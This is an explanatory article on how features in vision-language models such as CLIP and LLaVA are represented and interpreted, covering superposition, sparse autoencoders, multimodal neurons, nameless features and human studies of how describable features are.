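# Unclear features and image-text alignment in vision-language models

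## What is a feature in a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes both images and text. Some VLMs score how well a caption fits a picture, while others answer questions about a picture in writing. The field grew out of image captioning. A turning point came in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images collected from the internet. Chat assistants that accept photographs, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are also VLMs, though their makers have not published the designs.

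A VLM represents images and text internally as long lists of numbers. To understand what these numbers represent, researchers divide them into features, many of which have no description that people agree on. A related question is how the model's representation of a picture corresponds to its representation of the words for the same thing. Researchers call this correspondence alignment, which here does not refer to whether an AI system shares human values.

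### Contrastive models

A contrastive model such as CLIP consists of two separate networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector called an embedding, and both embeddings have the same length (between 512 and 1,024 numbers in the versions that OpenAI released). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and tried two kinds of image encoder, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is also a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It processes the caption between a start marker and an end marker, and its top-layer activations at the end marker represent the whole text. A separate learned matrix then maps each encoder's output into the shared embedding space.

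Closeness in that space means cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors after both are scaled to length 1. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Training works on batches of $N$ matching pairs. Write $u_i$ for the scaled embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for that of caption $j$. The similarities $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ fill a table with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, and the true pairs lie on its diagonal. The contrastive loss is

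$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

In the first logarithm, image $i$ is a multiple-choice question and the $N$ captions are the possible answers. In the second, caption $i$ is the question and the images are the possible answers. Lowering the loss moves true pairs closer together and false pairs further apart.

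The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities. Suppose an image has similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the only other caption. The right caption gets a probability of about 67% at $\tau = 0.07$ and more than 99% at $\tau = 0.01$. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but they capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 because training became unstable above that. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step compared over a billion pairings. SigLIP, a later contrastive model, drops the multiple-choice format and scores each pairing separately as a match or a non-match.

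CLIP's developers first trained a model to write the captions. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that only predicted which words occur in the caption. Replacing prediction with matching made learning another four times faster. The resulting model, CLIP, can classify pictures without any training on the classes, by embedding the name of each class as text and picking the name closest to the image. It equalled the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples on which ResNet-50 had trained. Yet image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, which researchers call the modality gap, so even a matching image and caption do not end up in the same place.

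### Generative models

A generative VLM writes text about a picture. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, has about the simplest design. Its vision encoder is one of CLIP's vision transformers, which divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and produces a vector for each patch. LLaVA takes these vectors from the encoder's next-to-last layer.

The vectors differ in length from the language model's inputs, so a connector converts them. In LLaVA, the connector is a single learned matrix. The converted vectors are the image tokens. They go before the tokens of the user's question, and the language model processes them layer by layer, exactly as it processes text, and produces its answer one token at a time. Later systems use different connectors. LLaVA 1.5 uses a small network instead of the matrix, and Qwen2-VL, from Alibaba, also merges each two-by-two block of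 neighbouring patches into one token.

LLaVA's developers trained it in two stages. First they adjusted only the connector, on 595,000 captioned images, with the vision encoder and the language model frozen. Then they trained the connector and the language model together on conversations about images. The loss is the usual one for language models,

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, \text{image tokens}, \text{question})$$

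where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the correct answer. The sum runs over text only. An image token therefore has no right answer of its own, and it matters to the loss only through the words that come after it. CLIP's training had not given the patch vectors a target either, since the contrastive loss compares one summary vector per picture. The vectors that carry the picture into the language model got their form as a by-product, twice over.

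### What "emergent" means

The features of a VLM are emergent in the sense that training rewards matching or captioning, and the internal features are whatever the weights develop as the loss falls. "Emergent" need not mean that anything appears suddenly. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that, for neural networks in general, we can inspect the arithmetic of every neuron, but nobody can say why that arithmetic produces the network's behaviour.

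The designers of an ordinary image classifier label its outputs, assigning one unit to "dog" and another to "bus". The coordinates of CLIP's embedding have no such labels, and the loss could not supply them because it depends on the embeddings only through their dot products. Applying the same rotation to all image and text embeddings leaves every dot product unchanged. The loss and classifications therefore stay the same, but each of the 512 coordinates now holds a different mixture and so represents something different.

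### Neurons and directions

That makes it awkward to take a representation apart in the most obvious way, number by number. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when this approach makes sense. In many layers, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. This is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a function gives the individual coordinates a special status, and the paper reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind. Coordinates have no special status in other vectors, such as word embeddings or the running vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Mixing the coordinates of these vectors with any invertible matrix, and undoing the mixing in the weights that follow, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. By the rotation argument, the coordinates of CLIP's shared space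 have no special status either.

Where coordinates have no special standing, researchers look for directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network's activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength with which its feature is present:

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + \dots$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w_i$ the fixed direction for feature $i$, and $x_i$ its strength. The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the pixels or words; only the step from strengths to activations is linear. A neuron is the special case where the direction runs along one coordinate. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues add that linear storage is practical because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature with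 a single dot product, whereas other formats need several layers. They believe the hypothesis holds widely but concede that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

"Feature" is hard to define. If any function of the input qualifies, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand qualify, then a regularity in protein chemistry that a network discovered before chemists did would not yet be a feature. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. For VLMs, the second definition is the one to avoid because it excludes unclear features. It is safer to call any neuron or direction that researchers treat as one unit a feature, whether or not anybody can say what it stands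 for.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more than $n$ features, with some interference between them.

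The smallest interesting case fits in a plane. Take three features and give them unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, then applying a ReLU.

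| Features active at strength 1 | Dot products with $w_1, w_2, w_3$ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the reading is perfect because the ReLU removes the negative interference. When two are active, each appears at half its true strength, so a reading of 0.5 on feature 1 could mean either that feature 1 is weakly active or that features 1 and 2 are both fully active. When all three are active, their vectors cancel, and the state is the same as when no feature is active.

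Superposition is worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because they are then seldom active together. If each of the three features is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active in about one in twenty of the cases where any is active. If each is active half the time, that share is 57%.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training finds such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane, the best arrangement is exactly the triangle above. Without the ReLU, storing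 more features than dimensions is never worthwhile. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Polysemanticity and superposition are different, though they are easy to confuse. If two features lie at right angles in the plane of two neurons, but are turned 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features and so look polysemantic. Yet there are no more features than dimensions, and a rotation separates the features completely. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The other two are features that the network stores nonlinearly and representations that do not break down into features at all.

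The distinction became a subject of debate in October 2026, when Cammarata, who had helped establish the older view, abandoned it. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. Cammarata blames the jumble in the network's late layers mostly on its architecture. He reports that with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret.

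He calls this a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told the press that the essay's standard for what counts as a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does can ever guarantee understanding all of it.

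Researchers disagree partly about what to measure. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons in language models add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking program and a question about the Gospels, and in both cases it adds the name "John". It would look polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is a much narrower test than asking whether everything that activates a neuron is related, since a neuron could pass it while contributing different concepts on different occasions. Superposition still explains how a network could represent more features than it has neurons, but a neuron that responds most strongly to a seemingly unrelated set of images is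 weak evidence of superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap, researchers need a way to find their directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract more than 4,000 features from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model. The method doesn't depend on what the vectors encode, so it also works on CLIP's embeddings, patch vectors inside a vision encoder, or image tokens inside a language model.

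Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $n$ directions, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$, the encoder and the decoder are

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

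The encoder computes $n$ activations, most of which should be zero. The decoder multiplies each by its direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of $x$. One such direction together with its activation is an SAE feature; papers also use the words latent, atom and concept. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets $b$ to lower

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

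The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations, which penalizes each active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every feature it finds. If the true strength of a single unit-length feature is $a$, the loss is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. The TopK rule avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest activations and setting the others to zero. With $k = 2$, for example, the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.9, 0, 0.7 and 0. Since $k$ fixes the sparsity directly, the penalty is no longer needed, and the main loss is just the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave better reconstructions than the ReLU version at the same sparsity. Some features still died, meaning that they stopped activating at some point in training. Up to 90% of a dictionary died without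 countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE, which used countermeasures and had 16 million features trained on GPT-4's activations.

A fixed $k$ gives a photograph of a blank wall as many features as one of a crowded street. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection across the batch.

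An SAE does not remove interference, because its encoder also computes feature activations with dot products. In the triangle, an encoder that uses the three true directions still gives features 1 and 2 values of only 0.5 each when both are fully active.

The bigger limitation is that neither loss contains a term for meaning. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each possible vector its own direction. It would be as sparse as possible, but it would be a lookup table with no interpretable structure. Real SAEs are far from that limit, but doing well on the losses still does not guarantee interpretable features. In the Gao team's experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model, increasing the number of active features helped recover properties the researchers expected to find, such as sentiment,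 but made the features harder to explain by simple patterns in the text.

A small error also doesn't mean that the reconstruction keeps what the model uses. When reconstructions from the 16-million-feature SAE replaced GPT-4's own activations, they scored 98.2% on a common measure where deleting the activations scores zero. But by another measure, the same substitution left GPT-4 predicting text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

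## In what ways can a feature's meaning be unclear?

Researchers use "meaning" for at least four different things when they interpret a feature, and a feature can be clear in one sense and unclear in another, so each sense needs its own evidence. For example, the label "dog" on a VLM feature may mean that pictures of dogs activate the feature most strongly, that people who look at those pictures agree on what they share, that the caption "a dog" activates the same feature, or that strengthening the feature makes the model more likely to answer "dog".

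| Sense of "meaning" | Question | How researchers check |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Which inputs activate the feature? | Collect inputs at high and moderate activation |
| Description | Can people say what those inputs share? | Write a label and test whether it predicts activation on new inputs |
| Cross-modal match | Does the same content activate the feature as image and as text? | Compare activations for matching images and captions |
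| Effect | What does the feature change in the output? | Remove or strengthen the feature and compare outputs |

The language-model neuron that adds the name "John" to both a password-cracking program and a question about the Gospels has a clear effect, but what activates it is unclear. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, citing experiments by Menon and colleagues with formal languages, which are artificial languages with exact grammars. In those experiments, SAE features tracked recognisable properties of the input but had little influence on what the model computed.

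A feature can lack a cross-modal match even when its meaning is otherwise clear. For example, a feature that activates on patches showing wheels could have an excellent description but no counterpart in the text encoder, because CLIP's training never compares patch vectors with text.

A feature can be described exactly without matching anything people would call a concept. Pierucci's team imagine a feature that makes the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to contain the letter "a". That description is complete, but it is hard to see what the feature would be for.

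### The Spider-Man neuron

Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) raised most of these problems early, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of CLIP's image encoder. Their best-known example is a neuron that responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of the character and pictures of the written word "spider". They compared it to a cell that neuroscientists found in a patient's brain in 2005, which responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

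The neuron is multimodal only in a limited sense. It belongs to the image encoder, so it receives written words as pixels. It responds to both a picture of a thing and a picture of the thing's name, but this does not show whether an image and a caption activate the same feature.

The Spider-Man neuron also responds to actual spiders. Other neurons in the study were similarly broad. One for Barack Obama also responded, more weakly, to Michelle Obama, and one for morning responded to pictures of breakfast. CLIP's training plausibly explains this. Photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man both tend to have captions that contain "spider", so grouping them does little harm and may help the model pick the right caption.

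CLIP's Spider-Man neuron could represent one concept or a cluster of associations. Its weaker activations favour a cluster, because the label "Spider-Man" does not predict them, though somebody who looks only at the images that activate it most will probably see one concept. The neuron's effect on classification also favours a cluster. When Goh's team examined how CLIP's features combine to recognise ImageNet classes, they found that the neuron matters for the class "barn spider", a role that the label leaves out.

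A feature description such as "responds to iPods", based on photographs of iPods, would not predict how CLIP responds to the written word. In one demonstration, CLIP gave a photographed apple an 85.6% probability of being a Granny Smith. After researchers stuck a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to the apple, CLIP gave "iPod" 99.7%. CLIP's classification treats an object's written name as evidence that the object is present, and that evidence can outweigh the object actually in the photograph. The demonstration does not show that a single neuron is responsible, because separate features for the object and the printed word could both feed the same class and produce the same mistake.

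The Spider-Man neuron is a mild case of a mixed feature, since its two subjects share a word. The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 was the standard example of a mixed feature until Cammarata argued that its inputs share a shape. Whether inputs count as unrelated depends on which relations the person describing them thinks of, and nobody can check every possible relation. The case for calling a feature mixed would be stronger if a different decomposition separated its inputs into parts, each with its own effect on the output.

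### Features that depend on the whole image

Each layer of a vision transformer passes information between patches, so the vector at one patch can carry information about the entire picture. A feature's label does not show how widely its evidence is spread across the picture. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) give the example of an SAE feature labelled "dog", which might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to fur. They call the extent of the evidence the feature's information scope and measure it by shifting the frame of the picture very slightly.

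One test enlarges a picture until it is one patch wider and taller than the encoder's grid, then cuts out two grid-sized crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. In CLIP's B/16 encoder, which has a grid of 14 by 14 patches, the two crops share 13 by 13 patches with identical pixels. The crops differ only in the position of these patches on the grid and in a strip of surroundings at the edge. A feature that responds to what a patch shows should activate on the same content in both crops.

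To compare the two activation maps, Ro's team scale each to add up to 1 and compute the earth mover's distance (EMD). This is the least work that turns one map into the other, where moving some activation costs its amount times the distance in patches. The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) averages this over the five pictures that activate the feature most strongly and divides by the diagonal of the shared grid:

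$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{5\,\sqrt{2}\,(p-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\text{EMD}(A_m, B_m)$$

Here $p$ is the number of patches along one side, and $A_m$ and $B_m$ are the scaled maps for picture $m$. If all of a feature's activation moves three patches across and four down, the distance is 5, which gives a score of 5/18.4, or 0.27, on the 13-by-13 grid. The score is 0 if the activation doesn't move.

Most features in the three CLIP encoders scored low, with separate peaks at higher scores. The researchers set each encoder's cutoff between 0.13 and 0.20, which put 15 to 32% of the features in the high-scoring group. The same split appeared in encoders trained without text, so it probably comes from vision transformers more than from matching images to captions.

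High-scoring features activate mainly on outlier tokens, which are patch vectors of unusual length that tend to appear on uninformative background. Earlier research found that these vectors lose the detail of their own patch and collect information about the whole image. In the B/16 encoder, the high-scoring group's average activation was 83 on outlier tokens and less than 2 on the others. The patch where such a feature activates may therefore show nothing that helps explain the feature. The images that activate these features also tend to have less in common, although Ro and colleagues found some features whose images were broadly related.

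A high score does not prove that a feature summarises the whole picture, because a feature that activated erratically would also score high. A feature can also score low without being local. For example, a feature for night scenes that activated evenly across every patch would have an equally flat map in both crops and score 0. The link to outlier tokens is better evidence for whole-image features. An ablation also supports this interpretation, because removing the low-scoring group impaired the labelling of image regions far more than removing the high-scoring group did. However, the low-scoring group is two to six times as large, which may explain part of the difference.

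### Features whose content comes from somewhere else

A feature in one part of an image can also carry information from another part. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "metonymy" for cases in which the representation of one part stands for the whole object. If birds with a certain beak colour usually have a certain leg colour, a model may encode the legs in the patches that show the beak.

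Their test used 11,788 photographs of birds with labels for attributes such as bill shape and wing colour. They divided each bird into parts, averaged the patch vectors within each part, and trained linear classifiers to predict the attributes from each part's vector. If the head's vector described only the head, it should predict the shape of the bill much better than the wing's vector does. Part specificity measures the advantage:

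$$\text{PS} = \text{accuracy from the matching part} - \text{accuracy from the other parts}$$

The researchers measure accuracy as mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, and average it over the parts. For CLIP, the advantage was only 0.025.

Some of this could come from the birds themselves, since a bird with a blue head may well have blue wings too. So the researchers ran the same encoder with the parts isolated, which prevents information from passing between head and wing. The advantage rose to 0.062. On photographs of faces, where a hat is little help in predicting a smile, isolation raised it from 0.040 to 0.272. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the classifier used averaged patch vectors without isolation and a separate summary vector for each part with it. But the advantage rose in all seven encoders that the researchers could test both ways.

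These experiments concern whole patch vectors, not single features, but they still weaken the evidence from heatmaps, which are commonly used to show where in the picture a feature activates. A feature for wing colour could produce a heatmap centred on the beak. The Contextual Dependency Score would probably miss this too, because both crops contain nearly the whole bird and the activation stays on the beak.

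It can make sense for a model to use the rest of the object. Aniraj and colleagues built a classifier that predicted facial attributes only from isolated parts, and it scored 63.5%, compared with 72.0% for an ordinary version. Spillover from the rest of the object misleads the person reading the heatmap more than it harms the prediction.

### Structure spread over several directions

All of these cases treat a feature as one neuron or one direction. Some content needs several directions, and each can look confusing by itself. In the best-known example, Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and the months on another. The models use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Saturday. A curved shape like this, on which nearby points represent similar content, is called a manifold.

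In an idealised version, the seven days sit at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at $k = 0$:

$$\text{day}_k = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 6$$

Along the first axis, Monday has the value 1, Tuesday and Sunday both have 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday have −0.22, and Thursday and Friday have −0.90. After a ReLU, a feature on this axis responds strongly to Monday, equally to Tuesday and Sunday, and not at all to the other four days, so it cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. The second axis separates those two days (0.78 and −0.78) but fails to separate some others. Together the two axes identify every day.

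An SAE assigns each feature a single direction, so when a model represents something as a circle, the SAE needs several features to cover it, each responding to one part. Its dictionary then lists separate features for what is one structure in the model. Hue is an obvious place to look for a similar structure in images, because colours run from red through green and blue back to red. Such features are hard to interpret because each direction is treated as a separate unit, and their content is easy to name once somebody plots the directions together.

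### Naming by a fixed vocabulary

Instead of inventing labels afterwards, researchers can fix the words first. SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewrites a CLIP image embedding as a weighted sum of the text embeddings of words and short phrases. For an image embedding $z$ and vocabulary embeddings $c_1, \dots, c_K$, it finds the weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\Big\lVert z - \sum_{j} w_j c_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |w_j|$$

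This is nearly the loss of a sparse autoencoder, but the dictionary is a list of words, and SpLiCE solves for each picture's weights separately. It might represent a holiday photograph as a weighted sum of "beach", "dog" and "frisbee". The residual, $z - \sum_j w_j c_j$, is the part of $z$ that this sum doesn't reproduce.

The modality gap makes part of that residual unavoidable. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces GRACE, a method that does not try to reconstruct the image embedding exactly. It starts from the cosine similarity between the picture and every word, and a small network lowers the weights of redundant or irrelevant words. GRACE then combines the word embeddings using these weights and applies a learned rotation to move the result towards the image embeddings. Training mainly aims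 to make each rebuilt embedding closer to its own original than to any other picture's, and to keep the similarities between pictures the same.

Both methods lose a good deal of accuracy. The version of CLIP that Peirone's team tested classified 61.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly with its original embeddings, 42.9% with SpLiCE's rebuilt embeddings, and 48.0% with GRACE's. GRACE preserved about 60% of the original model's predictions.

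At least some of the information lost in these results can be named, since ImageNet's classes all have names. The choice of vocabulary also affects the score. On a collection of flower species, CLIP scored 63.4%, while GRACE scored 32.1% with words from captions of ImageNet pictures and 25.1% with phrases from captions across the web. A residual can contain things that are missing from the vocabulary, things that text embeddings represent differently and, perhaps, things for which no word exists, and its size does not show which of these it contains.

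A test on videos shows more directly where the words and the model differ. The researchers compared four ways of moving the word embeddings towards the visual ones. They measured how often the rebuilt embeddings gave the same result as the original model in a retrieval task, and how well the word weights predicted people's ratings of how similar two videos were.

| How GRACE maps the word embeddings | Agreement with the original model | Correlation with human ratings |
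|---|---|---|
| No change | 67.1% | 0.539 |
| Rotation | 77.9% | 0.510 |
| Any linear map | 79.9% | 0.483 |
| Small neural network | 80.4% | 0.479 |

As the rebuilt embeddings reproduced the model's choices more closely, the weights resembled human judgement less. This may be because a less constrained map lets a word contribute something other than its meaning, which improves the rebuilt embeddings but makes the word a less accurate label for what it contributes.

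The names can mislead even with the rotation. GRACE returned "casio g", apparently a fragment of a watch's brand name, among the strongest words for digital watches. It also returned "casio g" for digital clocks, cassette players and oscilloscopes. Peirone's team suggest that it stands for devices with digital displays, in which case it was just the nearest entry in the vocabulary. GRACE's weights always add up to 1, so it cannot leave a picture unnamed. The researchers define a concept as a unit that a person would use to describe the input, which rules out unnamed concepts before the search begins, though they acknowledge that this definition is approximate.

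### Features for which no word exists

Pierucci and colleagues extend this complaint to interpretability as a whole. A probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations, needs human-labelled examples. Network Dissection, an older method for image models, compares neurons with a fixed list of objects, parts, textures and colours. SAEs need no labels in training, but researchers usually evaluate them by whether people can label the resulting features. If most features in the literature look familiar, how people searched for them may be the reason. The team compare this to Fermi's puzzle about why nobody has met any aliens in such a large universe. They use the term "xeno-representation" for a representation that humans have no adequate concept for. They wrote mainly about language models, but expect the effect to be stronger in models that combine several kinds of input.

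They use a counting argument to support the possibility that a feature has no short description. They count any set of internal states as a property, which a state has if it belongs to the set. A network with $N$ possible states therefore has $2^N$ properties. Ten neurons that are either on or off have 1,024 states and about $10^{308}$ properties. Only about $10^{143}$ texts of 100 characters can be written with 26 letters and the space, so almost all of these properties have no description of that length.

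But nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that would be useless to any model. Pierucci's team acknowledge this, and they reserve "representation" for structure that a model encodes reliably and uses. The argument shows that nameless features are possible, but not whether training produces any. Language models learn mostly from what people write, and CLIP's loss rewards agreement with captions, so training pushes both strongly toward features that people have words for.

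A feature can also lack a single word and still be easy to describe. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue where English has one, yet an English speaker can see the difference and describe it in two words. Smell is a better precedent for features that are hard to name. Researchers have trained a network that places odour molecules in a learned space, the Principal Odor Map, which also predicts receptor, brain and behavioural responses in distantly related animals. People have few words for most of that structure, but it is regular enough to measure. Researchers can therefore use a representation before anyone has named its dimensions, though this does not show that no adequate concept could exist.

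Pierucci's team propose three requirements for a candidate feature. Researchers must be able to find it again in different contexts, changing it must affect what the model does, and attempts to describe it must remain weak or contradictory while the feature stays stable. They recommend comparing its effect with that of random directions of matched size, and testing on data not used to discover it.

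The rival explanation is that nameless features are badly extracted. Training an SAE again on the same data can give different features, so an unclear feature may be a scrap of several clearer ones. Consider an example that Pierucci's team made up, a feature active for the following inputs:

- a deceptive promise in a conversation
- a deceptive cadence in music, where the harmony turns away from the expected ending
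- an exception that changes how a legal rule applies
- a late branch that changes a program's result
- a scene in which the apparent subject turns out to be part of the background

They suggest that the feature might represent something more exact than the human idea of an overturned expectation. A sceptic would call it mixed.

The two explanations predict different results. If the feature is an accident of extraction, a second SAE should often miss it or split it into several features, and strengthening it should have scattered effects. If the model uses the distinction, other extraction methods should recover a similar structure, and strengthening the feature should have the same specific effect in all five settings. Even this would not show that people cannot describe the feature, because, as Pierucci's team concede, somebody may later find an ordinary account of it.

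Researchers have already made sense of several unclear features. If Cammarata is right, the cat-and-car neuron only needed a better description. The circle of weekdays became visible when researchers plotted two directions together, and outlier tokens made more sense once researchers looked beyond the patches where they occur. These cases are weaker evidence against nameless features than they seem, because a list of solved cases leaves out any that nobody can solve. Still, the features that Pierucci's team describes are hypothetical, and the team reports none that has passed its own tests. When a feature in a VLM is unclear, the better first guess is still that it was poorly extracted or poorly described.

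## How many features can people describe, and do automatic scores agree?

A paper can show a dozen features from a dictionary of thousands, and researchers naturally choose ones that make sense. To find out how often people can describe a feature, researchers need a broader sample and a task that people can fail.

### Pointing and describing

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) gave people two such tasks in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, using features from six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained to predict human labels, CLIP and SigLIP were trained with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone. For each model, the team trained a TopK SAE, with 38 active features per patch, on patch vectors from the end of the network.

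The study used 559 ImageNet photographs from different broad categories and picked the three features that contributed most to a classifier's prediction for each one. It left out features active on more than 10% of patches. The number of features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. The results therefore concern features that help a classifier recognise objects, rather than a random sample, and these may be easier to describe than the rest.

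Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, with a heatmap for each photograph. In one task they clicked where they expected the feature to activate in a new photograph. In the other they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Of about 440 participants, 377 passed the quality checks, and the team analysed their roughly 13,400 responses.

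The score for clicks, localizability, compares the clicked spot with a heatmap of the new photograph. If $p$ is the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked pixel, and $p_\mu$ is the share that lies below the heatmap's mean, then

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2(1 - p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

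If 80% of a heatmap's pixels lie below its mean activation, a click on a pixel with higher activation than 95% of the others scores 0.875. A click on a spot of average activation always scores 0.5, which Colin's team treat as chance. Random clicks would average only 0.35 on this heatmap, so the scale slightly underrates features that activate in one small area.

The team scored each description's plausibility by cutting a small square around the most active point of each of the nine photographs and using CLIP to measure the average cosine similarity between the squares and the description. Using squares helps more precise descriptions score higher. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 on whole photographs, but on the squares the longer description scored 0.29 and the shorter one 0.26. Descriptions paired with pictures from a different feature average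 0.19. A separate agreement score uses a language model that embeds sentences to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

| Model | Learned from | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
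| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The four newer models all scored below ViT-B, a model of about the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. SigLIP had the lowest plausibility of all, although one might expect learning from captions to produce features that are easy to put into words.

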